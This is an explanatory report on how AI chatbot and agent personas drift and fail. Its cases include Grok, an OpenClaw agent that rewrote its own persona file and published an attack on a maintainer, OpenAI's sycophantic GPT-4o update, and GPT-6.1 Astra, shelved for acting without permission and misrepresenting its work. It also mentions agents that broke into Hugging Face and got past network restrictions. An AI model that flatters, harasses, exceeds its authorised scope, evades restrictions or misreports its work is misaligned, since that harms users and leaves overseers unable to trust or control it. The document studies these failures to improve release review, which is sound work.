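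The update had accidentally restored some old instructions. One began "You tell it like it is", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that the instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, so a Nazi post would get a Nazi reply. On this account, xAI's instructions and users' posts together changed Grok's persona, and xAI could undo the change by deleting the instructions.

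The statement leaves out another change to Grok's instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. She thinks Grok's training probably contributed too. xAI said the faulty update was independent of the underlying model, which may be true, but how a model responds to an instruction to mirror extremists still depends on its training.

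### Agents that edit their own persona

An AI *agent* is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as running code or posting online. OpenClaw, a popular system for running agents, stores an agent's persona in a text file called SOUL.md and its long-term notes in another called MEMORY.md. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains that OpenClaw adds both files to the model's context on every turn, and that agents can change their own configuration. If an agent adds "never back down" to its persona file, that line will carry over into new conversations and affect everything the agent does next, including its later edits to the file.

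The personality of an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun may have shifted without retraining in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library matplotlib, rejected code the agent had submitted, and the agent then published a 1,100-word attack on him. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reproduces the persona file that the agent's anonymous operator later shared. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God", told it to have strong opinions and not to stand down, and ended by inviting it to update the file as it learned who it was.

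Shambaugh considers whether the operator wrote the file to be so combative or the agent made itself more combative through repeated edits. Spelling mistakes in several lines suggest that the operator wrote it that way. But the operator claimed to have given little guidance and not to know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared or changed. Other lines read like AI writing, and the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. However, the operator had an obvious reason to play down their part, and the file included an instruction for the agent to tell its user about any changes.

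Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely supplied some of the lines and the agent added others. He gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without anyone directing it, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an AI. The case shows that an agent with a plain-English persona file can seriously misbehave without any special trick to defeat the model's safety training, but it doesn't establish that the agent's persona drifted.

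*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment with 13 OpenClaw agents, none of which could edit its own SOUL.md. The researchers imposed this restriction to prevent the "personality drift documented" by Shambaugh, although he had offered drift as only one possibility. The precaution was sensible, but it means the experiment can't show what happens when agents do edit their personas.

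The memory studies show that text from one conversation can change a model's behaviour in another, but they didn't follow an agent that keeps rewriting its own persona file. To measure lasting drift, researchers would need to save each version of the file and test every version on the same questions with the same model. Even a full set of saved files might not have explained Rathbun's behaviour, because its operator kept switching it between models from different companies.

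## Why did OpenAI's review let a sycophantic update through in 2025?

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become excessively flattering. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

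OpenAI had reviewed the update before releasing it, and some of its testers had sensed a problem. The company described the review a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). In November the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

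### What did each check find?

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared prompts | Generally good | Helped to pick the shortlist |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced designers who talked to it at length | Some said it "felt" slightly off | Managers overruled them |
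| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates | Could stop a release, but none tested for sycophancy |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it and came back more often | Main reason for releasing it |

OpenAI also did red-teaming, but only for frontier models and risky new kinds of product. It expected this update to be fairly subtle, and its account doesn't mention red-teaming it.

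None of the checks measured sycophancy, although the risk was well known. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

Most of the safety evaluations that could block a release dealt with people trying to misuse the model, but a sycophantic model can also harm users who aren't trying to misuse it. OpenAI had some tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements), but it used them more to track progress than to block releases.

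The A/B test was misleading because it counted sycophancy as a success. Cheng and colleagues later found that people tend to rate flattering answers higher, so a more flattering version should win a comparison based on what users like. Testing the update on more people would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Why did changes that looked good separately go wrong together?

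The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In the wedding speech example, the flattering answer earned the higher reward once the weight on approval passed 0.43. Suppose the weight starts at 0.30, and each of three changes has the same effect as raising it by 0.05. A team that tests the changes one at a time gets 0.35 each time, so the candid answer still earns more. With all three changes the weight is 0.45, and training favours flattery. These numbers are invented, but they show why a team has to test the combined model for sycophancy even if every component looked fine alone. OpenAI tested its combined model, but not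 for sycophancy.

Other explanations from inside the company mostly fit this one. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who later examined the update concluded that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer whom Georgetown Law quotes, said the update had also launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so training may have been only part of the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no measurements that separate the effects of the individual changes.

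### How clear was the testers' warning?

Engineers had produced many candidate versions and shortlisted those with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version that staff came to call HH did best in the A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and too effusive in praising users.

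The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The Times reporters, citing three employees, write that the Model Behavior team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. In that case, the review had no reliable way to turn staff concerns into questions that managers had to answer.

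OpenAI released HH because of positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". Neither account names the person who approved the release. Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

The managers had some reason to go ahead, because "slightly off" is a vague complaint and a company that treated every such remark as a veto would release very little. But they could have delayed the update while someone looked into the complaint. If a delay does harm D, a bad release does harm L, and the delay would expose the fault, it is better to wait whenever the probability of a fault exceeds D/L. If a bad release does 20 times as much harm as a week's delay, waiting is better when that probability is above 5%. It is less certain that a week would have exposed this fault. Public sycophancy tests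 existed, but tests of that kind missed much of the flattery that Williams et al. and Zhang et al. trained into their models.

### What did the rollback restore?

OpenAI watched the new version over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses". However, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company adds that it also adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in use,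 but concedes that a prompt has less effect than further training. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

HH was public for only about four days, but ChatGPT's default model was sycophantic for much longer. It was replaced in August, when GPT-5, which was less validating, took over from GPT-4o. There were signs of trouble before HH too. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so it can't show that the current one is already too flattering.

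### Which reforms can outsiders check?

The most important promise was to make personality and other behaviour *launch-blocking*, meaning that a concern about them would be enough by itself to stop a release. OpenAI committed itself to blocking releases on the basis of proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process
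- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- give more weight to spot checks
- sometimes try new versions on volunteers in an "alpha" phase
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations

Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not arranged any independent check of its fixes. OpenAI has since published its own test results.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
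|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | GPT-4o: 0.145 | GPT-5's fast model: 0.052; its reasoning model: 0.040 |
| Emotional reliance (higher is better) | GPT-5, August 2025: 0.507 | GPT-5, October 2025: 0.976 |
| Mental health (higher is better) | GPT-5, August 2025: 0.273 | GPT-5, October 2025: 0.926 |

The sycophancy scores are good evidence that OpenAI started testing for sycophancy. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also sampled real answers and found sycophancy 69% less common in those given to free users and 75% less common in those given to paying users. But the card doesn't give a score at which OpenAI would have held GPT-5 back. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which may have taught the model to avoid whatever the scorer detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that such training may leave subtler flattery in place, though it accepts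 that reducing blatant flattery is a large improvement for now.

OpenAI later made GPT-5 slightly warmer, and this time it announced the change, on X. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, reproduces the announcement. OpenAI said the model would use phrases such as "Good question" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but the announcement included no figures. OpenAI had promised to test and disclose small personality changes like this one.

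OpenAI later said, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the scores as the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policies. OpenAI released the August version of GPT-5 before these tests existed and scored it afterwards. The company had nevertheless claimed, in *Helping people when they need it most*, that GPT-5 was meaningfully better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. That may be true relative to GPT-4o, even though the August version failed about half of a hard test.

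The improvement in October is probably real but smaller than the table suggests. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a new model would tend to score better on them even if it were no safer overall. On emotional reliance, the share of bad answers fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a drop of 95%. Clinicians who judged 507 answers to difficult conversations found only 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians' figure is the more cautious guide, although the two comparisons use different baselines and clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across all the mental health topics.

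### What do the 2026 system cards add?

OpenAI has kept testing for emotional reliance. For its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), it ran long conversations with simulated users who tried to draw out bad answers. The new model did somewhat worse on emotional reliance than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, but OpenAI said the difference was not statistically significant. The difference could be noise, or the test could have been too small to confirm a real decline. OpenAI also looked for undesirable answers during online experiments and found no increase. It said it would investigate why these results differed from the offline ones. This is a better use of live testing than in April 2025, when the company mainly looked at what users liked.

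A significantly worse score doesn't automatically stop a release. Two of GPT-5.5 Instant's scores fell by statistically significant amounts, from 0.867 to 0.703 for handling requests for gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 for sexual content. OpenAI released the model with an added filter for graphic sexual content and extra protections for users it believed to be under 18.

In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi saw no improvement in the related GPT-5.5 model on mental health measures, and complained that these measures only track policy violations. An answer can follow every policy and still flatter the user, so one that called the groom's speech hilarious would probably pass.

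OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that the company's new flagship did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. OpenAI also tested deception in some detail and found, for instance, that Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra. But neither the safety and health sections of the GPT-5.5 Instant card nor the safety, health and alignment sections of the Astra card give a separate sycophancy score like the one for GPT-5. OpenAI may still run that test internally, but readers of those sections can't tell whether the newer models flatter people more or less than GPT-5 did.

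### Did GPT-6.1 Astra show that behaviour can now stop a release?

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A New York Times report also attributed the decision to safety standards (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

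According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a job is complete. But it sometimes continued without asking the user's permission, or turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI plans to investigate what made the behaviour worse and to keep refining the underlying model.

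This is a change from 2025, when OpenAI mostly used its deception tests to track progress. It had also promised to treat deception as launch-blocking. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company announced that it had begun requiring models to pass alignment tests before even staff could use them. However, the public can't judge how strict the standard was. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Journal's report did not identify. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure at the time. Its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and it had just paused some work on its most capable models after another agent got past network restrictions.

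The decision also doesn't test the hardest promise from 2025, because GPT-6.1's measurements were bad. HH's measurements had looked good, but the experts were uneasy. Neither the system cards nor the reports about GPT-6.1 describe a case in which OpenAI stopped a model because its testers distrusted its personality, even though users liked it.

The closest case is a planned feature, an "adult mode" for erotic conversations. OpenAI halted it indefinitely in March 2026, saying it wanted long-term research on how intimate chats affect people. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, also calls the project a "side quest", so commercial priorities may have played a part.

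### Is it enough to correct mistakes quickly?

OpenAI argues that its evaluations can't catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtle changes in tone. It therefore intends to keep fixing problems quickly. The April rollback gives this argument some support. Users complained at once, and OpenAI changed the prompt within about three days of starting the rollout. A longer review with the same tests might have found nothing.

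But OpenAI could have found this fault before the public did. Its guidelines warned against sycophancy, and its testers had noticed something wrong. The company had also tried the update on real users before the full release, but their enthusiasm misled it.

Even a few days was a long time because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. In October, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At the same rate, that would have been 350,000 people a week in April. OpenAI stresses that such estimates are uncertain, and not all of these people would have talked to HH, but a rollback couldn't undo any decisions they had already made on its advice.

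Fast correction also depends on people noticing the fault and disliking it. HH's flattery was so crude that users complained immediately, whereas GG's was mild enough that OpenAI restored GG as the fix. The company must also recognise that the behaviour is a fault. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A team that responds quickly to daily user numbers could bring the flattery back.

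## What should developers ask before release?

Some of OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with HH, but the review did not require managers to find out what. A team can avoid this by writing down its questions, and who must answer them, before anyone sees a test result. Asking the questions below in order saves work because an early answer can make later ones unnecessary.

1. What is the persona for? The team names the people it should help and says how it would know that it had helped them. "To be engaging" isn't enough, since flattery is engaging too.
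2. Why must it adapt at all? If a fixed persona would do the job, most of the risks of learning disappear.
3. Which channels of influence are open? For each one, the team records who can use it, whom it affects and who can undo the result.
4. What may never change, whatever users do?
5. Who could exploit each trait, and how?
6. Who could be hurt even if nobody attacks?
7. What do users know, and what have they agreed to?
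8. What evidence would stop the release? The team sets the figures in advance, and decides whose objections count when the figures look good.

The fixed rules in question 4 need to be specific enough for a tester to tell when the system breaks them. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 with rules that the model should not role-play with teenagers, claim to be sentient or be their friend. The watchdog Common Sense Media tested it and found that the block on role-play worked. But when a tester wrote that other friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Role-play is fairly easy to recognise, but a rule against being a friend doesn't specify which sentences the model should avoid.

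A rule for stopping a release has to be just as specific. IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media's testers wrote openly about suicide and self-harm from more than a dozen new teen accounts, in sessions of up to an hour, and that none triggered an alert to a parent. OpenAI replied that alerts work only once a parent's account has been linked for three hours. Common Sense Media said this applied to some of its accounts but not all. The two sides would have had less to argue about if OpenAI had written down how soon an alert must work.

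Question 6 is easy to neglect because it doesn't involve anyone who means harm. In 2020 OpenAI supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that many users fell in love with their companions, and that some were distraught when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked the model about suicide and eating disorders and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues thought adults should be free to do as they liked, and OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger later said that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

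### How can a team anticipate misuse trait by trait?

For each trait, developers can ask what it is good for, how someone would misuse it, and what the system might learn from the result. If the system learns from a misuse, the effect can continue after the person responsible has left. These questions are more useful than a general warning that people might misuse the persona, which is true of any persona and doesn't help anyone design a safeguard.

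| Trait | Legitimate use | Likely misuse | What the system might learn | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | Speaking in a style people find natural | Getting it to repeat insults or coded abuse | That abuse is normal speech here | Let it understand any wording but use only approved words |
| Agreeableness | Putting nervous users at ease | Seeking approval for a cruel or dangerous plan | To side with whoever is asking | Test it with users who are in the wrong, and don't reward advice for being popular |
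| Warmth | Comfort after a bad day | Drawing it into a romance, or using affection to sell subscriptions | To cling, because people who feel needed come back | Forbid claims that it misses or needs the user |
| Memory | Saving people from repeating themselves | Planting false notes or extracting someone else's | To treat a passing remark as a lasting preference | Let users see and delete notes, and keep private notes out of public replies |
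| Edgy humour | Satire and banter | Passing off abuse of a real person as a joke | That cruelty gets laughs | Allow jokes about situations but not about people who haven't joined in |
| Gendered or youthful character | Believable fiction | Sexual abuse of the character | To play along, or to flirt first | Leave out age and gender unless the purpose requires them, and end abusive chats |
| Initiative | Reminders and check-ins | Getting it to pester somebody | That late-night messages get answers | Let users choose times and topics, and stop after one unanswered message |

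Some of these misuses can happen without a malicious user. *Lifelong Learning Dialogue Systems* proposed that a chatbot should learn when a person likes to talk and when they are busy, so it could start conversations at good moments. Liu and Mazumder intended this as a convenience, but a companion that learns from return visits could use the same information to message people when they are lonely. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika reviews, found 177 complaints that the bot kept making sexual advances, often after the user had shown discomfort, and 106 about unwanted exchanges of photos. Complaints can't show how common this was among all users, but they show that the bot imposed a trait on some people who didn't want it.

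The column of legitimate uses is there because a team that lists only dangers will tend to ban things. Character.AI, an app for making and talking to characters, shut out users under 18 in November 2025 after pressure over suicides linked to its use. Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?* describes a study of 2,236 posts by 13- to 17-year-olds in the app's official community. One teenager had written a three-book saga through conversations with characters. Others asked characters from favourite books for comfort or a pep talk before a maths test. The ban may still have been right, but it also stopped teenagers from using the app in these ways.

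Developers also need to check traits in combination. The seven in the table make 21 pairs, and some pairs are worse than either trait alone. A bot with memory and edgy humour could joke about something the user once confided, and a bot with warmth and initiative could message the user at midnight to say it misses them.

### Would these questions have caught Lee Luda?

On 23 December 2020, the Seoul startup Scatter Lab released Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda), a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. The company suspended it within three weeks. Luda is a good test of the questions because Scatter Lab had expected misuse and run a long trial.

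Users on message boards soon exchanged ways to have sexual conversations with Luda, under titles such as "How to make Luda a sex slave". In The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021), Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, said he had expected this and had expected people to abuse a bot of either gender. But his main safeguard was a list of banned words, which he admitted couldn't block everything. Choi reports in *Looks Like Lesbian Genitalia"… 'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy* that users got round it with euphemisms. Scatter Lab had answered the first half of question 5 but had not found an adequate safeguard. Question 6 should have worried the company even more, since about 85% of Luda's users were teenagers, as Shim (2021) reports in *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics*.

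Scatter Lab tested Luda with some 2,000 people over about six months, its chief executive told Chea (2021) in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*. The company built its list of banned words from those conversations. Luda then drew 820,000 users, who knew far more ways to provoke it.

Luda also said hateful things, for example that lesbians were disgusting. Newspapers compared it to Tay, and Shim wrote that users' conversations had fed its learning. The chief executive denied that Luda learned from these conversations immediately, and said that staff would first label what was acceptable. Luda's design supports his account, since it chose its replies from a database of 100 million messages that women in their twenties had sent on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. A hateful reply was therefore probably something a woman had written in private. Lee Jae-woong,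 the founder of the internet company Daum, blamed Scatter Lab more than the users, and wanted an audit for discrimination before Luda returned.

Scatter Lab's worst failure concerns Question 7. It trained Luda on messages from two of its other apps, to which people had submitted their chats, in one case to find out how much a partner loved them. South Korea's privacy regulator found that the company had used 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. Scatter Lab had also posted 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, with 22 first names and 34 locations still in them. The apps' terms mentioned "New Service Development", but the regulator ruled that users could not have guessed from this phrase that their messages would be used to develop a chatbot.

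People still disagree about how much Luda itself revealed. *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Kim Bo-eun, 2021) reports that Luda's answers included names, addresses and bank account numbers. The chief executive claimed that the company had stripped all letters and numbers from the database, and that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics".

In April 2021 the regulator imposed a penalty of 103.3 million won for eight violations, or about 172 won (15 US cents) for each person whose messages Scatter Lab used. In June 2025 a Seoul court rejected the company's argument that training Luda was "scientific research" and awarded up to 400,000 won per plaintiff, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. Scatter Lab has appealed.

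Scatter Lab had corrected several of these faults when Luda returned in October 2022. The new version wrote its own sentences. The company had also replaced personal details in the training data, asked the app's users for consent again, and begun penalising abusive users. It checked a random sample of replies and judged 99.56% of them safe, above its target of 99%, according to Seungjin Lee, in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. If unsafe replies occur independently at that rate, a person who receives 300 replies has a 73% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9956³⁰⁰). In the same announcement, Scatter Lab presented it as a success that the share of users with more than 300 exchanges on their first day had risen by 67%.

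Its later app, Zeta, makes that measure of success part of the training. Users choose between two replies, and Scatter Lab retrains its model on their choices to find what is most "emotionally engaging". *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens* (Moon, 2025) describes one popular character who sends late-night messages and alternates between aloofness and affection, and another who says he will keep loving the user even after a reset. The company estimates that most users are under 20. Scatter Lab has learned a lot about consent to data use since Luda, but the measure of success it gives in answer to question 1 still rewards personas that are hard to leave.

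### How does published guidance compare?

Microsoft published ten guidelines for conversational bots in 2018, two years after Tay. Like the list above, they start with the bot's purpose. They also include disclosing that it is a bot, guarding against misuse and handing over to a person when a conversation goes beyond what the bot can do. None of the ten headings concerns how a bot may change through use.

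*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, by Emily Dinan and colleagues (2021), comes closer to the eight questions. It distinguishes a bot that produces harmful content itself, as Tay did, from one that goes along with a user's harmful remarks and one that gives unsafe advice in situations such as a medical emergency. Developers then consider the intended use, the audience and the possible effects, test for those effects, consult outsiders, and finally use feedback to improve the model. The later experiments on sycophancy suggest that this last step can create risks as well as reduce them.

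Korean guidance issued after Luda focuses more on what users contribute. In 2023 the industry body KISO issued what it called the first chatbot-specific ethics guidelines from a private organisation. Its members, including Naver, Kakao and Scatter Lab, apply them voluntarily (KISO, 2023). South Korea's *Guidelines for User Protection* (2025) cover all generative AI services. They devote one of six sections to how companies collect and use what people type in, and another to protecting users' dignity and reputation.

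OpenAI's rules for teenagers are narrower than any of these documents, but a tester can show when a product breaks them. Showing that a product fails to "respect diversity" is much harder. General principles help a team decide which questions to ask, but the team still has to turn its answers into rules it can test.

### Can developers tell who is vulnerable?

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab carried out two studies of emotional use of ChatGPT in late 2024. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 4,076 users of its voice mode. About 43% were "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice mode on at least one day. Power users were slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The researchers also used programs to search over 3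 million conversations for emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness, and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of these cues.

This shows that averages can hide the people a review should worry about, just as overall scores hid the susceptible 2% of users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. It doesn't show how many such people there are, because users chose whether to answer the survey, and it appeared only on the website although the voice mode had started on phones. The programs also covered only English conversations and sometimes misclassified them.

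In the second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, though some used it less. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time chatting each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels of each.

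However, participants chose how long to chat, so heavy use may have caused their loneliness or resulted from it. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole trial, but every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could be responsible, as Fang and colleagues point out.

At equal amounts of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and dependent than people who typed, but these advantages disappeared with longer daily use. The New York Times simplified this result when it said that the voice mode made no difference. In exploratory analyses, people who form strong attachments tended to end up lonelier, and those who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it.

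The trial provides little evidence about the most worrying products. Its participants were 40 years old on average and chatted for about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Moon's article cites two estimates of how long Zeta's users spend on the app, both higher than the heaviest trial user's average. One is 2 hours and 46 minutes a day, and the other is 17.3 hours a month, or about 35 minutes a day. The first may be higher because it counts only days on which people open the app.

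These studies give developers a reason to examine heavy users separately and ask what the persona does for them, but not a basis for diagnosing anyone. To find out whether long use causes loneliness, a developer could give a random half of its users a daily time limit, but it would have to consider whether it needed their consent.

### When does a product test become research on people?

The US Common Rule, one of the codes behind van de Poel's conditions, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The trial with 981 people fits that definition, and an ethics board approved it. A company might give half its customers the engaging voice, without telling them, to see whether they come back more often. It can call this product development because it only wants to learn about its own product, even though a lonely customer faces the same risk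 as in the trial.

Before running an experiment on users, developers should ask what it might do to them. Ordinary terms of service are enough consent for a test of whether people prefer short or long weather reports. But a test of whether an AI companion gets more visits when it says "I missed you" works by making people more attached, so the team should ask for their consent first. The same applies to tests of flattery, jealousy or late-night messages. Children should not be included in such tests unless a parent agrees and an independent board has approved the plan.

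Companies can rightly object that people behave differently when they know about a test, and that volunteers aren't typical. A company can still ask people to join a pool for persona experiments, telling them what kinds of change they might meet but not exactly when. Participants can leave at any time, and the company can tell them afterwards what it did. Some tests would take longer or produce less precise results.

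A team may misjudge how risky a test is. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, so a rule that required consent only for risky tests would probably have allowed its A/B test to run without consent. A team could avoid relying on its own forecast by requiring consent whenever a test changes the persona and measures success by approval or return visits.

The rulings against Scatter Lab concerned data, not experiments, but they also show the risk of vague terms. Users learn about as little from "We may test new features" as they did from "New Service Development". The company also tried to call its work research to avoid asking for consent, whereas a company running an A/B test has an incentive not to call it research. In either case, the label should not decide whether users are asked for consent.

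### A worked case: a chatbot for a football club

Suppose a company plans to release Scout, a chatbot for the online forum of an amateur football club. The club has 2,000 members, including some under 18. Scout answers questions about fixtures, greets newcomers, remembers members and copies their slang.

Scout is meant to help newcomers get answers and start talking to other members. The team will therefore count how many newcomers go on to talk to people on the forum, not how many messages Scout receives.

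Scout's memory is justified because members shouldn't have to keep repeating which team they play for. Its use of slang is harder to justify because it only makes Scout sound less stiff. Scout has to understand slang, but the developers can let it do so without using slang itself, which leaves much less for anyone to exploit.

The company will keep the model's weights frozen and won't train on the chats. Scout's behaviour can then change only through the current conversation, the notes about each member, and the forum posts from which it collects new slang. The slang list needs the most care because one post could change how Scout talks to all 2,000 members. Whatever else changes, Scout must say that it is a bot, use no slurs, give nobody a nickname, and never tell one member what another has told it.

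The team then looks for ways to exploit mimicry. For example, ten players might try to humiliate a teammate called Danny by calling every bad pass "a Danny". If Scout adopts any word that three members have used, three of the ten are enough to make it adopt this one. Liu and Mazumder's check with randomly chosen users works better. With 200 active members and three random checkers, the chance that all three are among the ten is (10 × 9 × 8) / (200 × 199 × 198), or about 1 in 11,000.

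But honest members may not know that Danny is a real person who hates the joke. If each checker has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong, all three will approve the word 51% of the time. The team therefore requires a moderator who knows the members to approve each word, and bans words based on a person's name from the list.

Scout could also hurt someone even if nobody attacks it. For example, a girl in the junior team might tell it in a private chat that she has been skipping meals. A week later, in a public thread about the team dinner, Scout might remember this and kindly ask whether she is eating better, revealing her secret. Copied slang could also put off the newcomers Scout is meant to help, and a member might feel mocked if Scout imitated his dialect.

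Members should see a short notice that explains what Scout remembers, and memory should stay off until they switch it on. They can read and delete their notes. Scout will also use words from the posts of some people who never talk to it, so the forum has to announce this and let them exclude their posts.

The team decides in advance to stop the release if Scout reveals a private note even once in 500 attempts to extract one. Even if Scout passes, its true failure rate could still be about 0.6%, or six leaks in every 1,000 attempts, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n after n attempts without a failure. The team therefore also changes the design so that Scout receives no private notes when it replies in public, and only a member's own notes in a private chat.

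It rejects Scout as originally planned and approves a narrower version on these conditions:

- Only adults who volunteer can use it at first, and members under 18 get no memory even if the club later admits them.
- It uses only slang that a moderator has approved, and it sends no messages first except one greeting to each newcomer.
- One leaked note or one slur stops the release. So does an objection from the club's moderators that Scout is unkind to newcomers, however well members rate it.
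- Any new model, channel or trait sends the team back to question 1.
- After three months, the club compares the newcomers who used Scout with those who did not. If they talk to other members no more often, it switches Scout off.

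## How can a changing personality be red-teamed?

Many safety tests ask a fresh copy of a system one question and grade the answer. Scout, the football club's chatbot, could pass hundreds of these on its first day and still be sneering at newcomers a month later. To red-team a changing personality, testers need to see how the system behaves late in a long conversation and after weeks of use.

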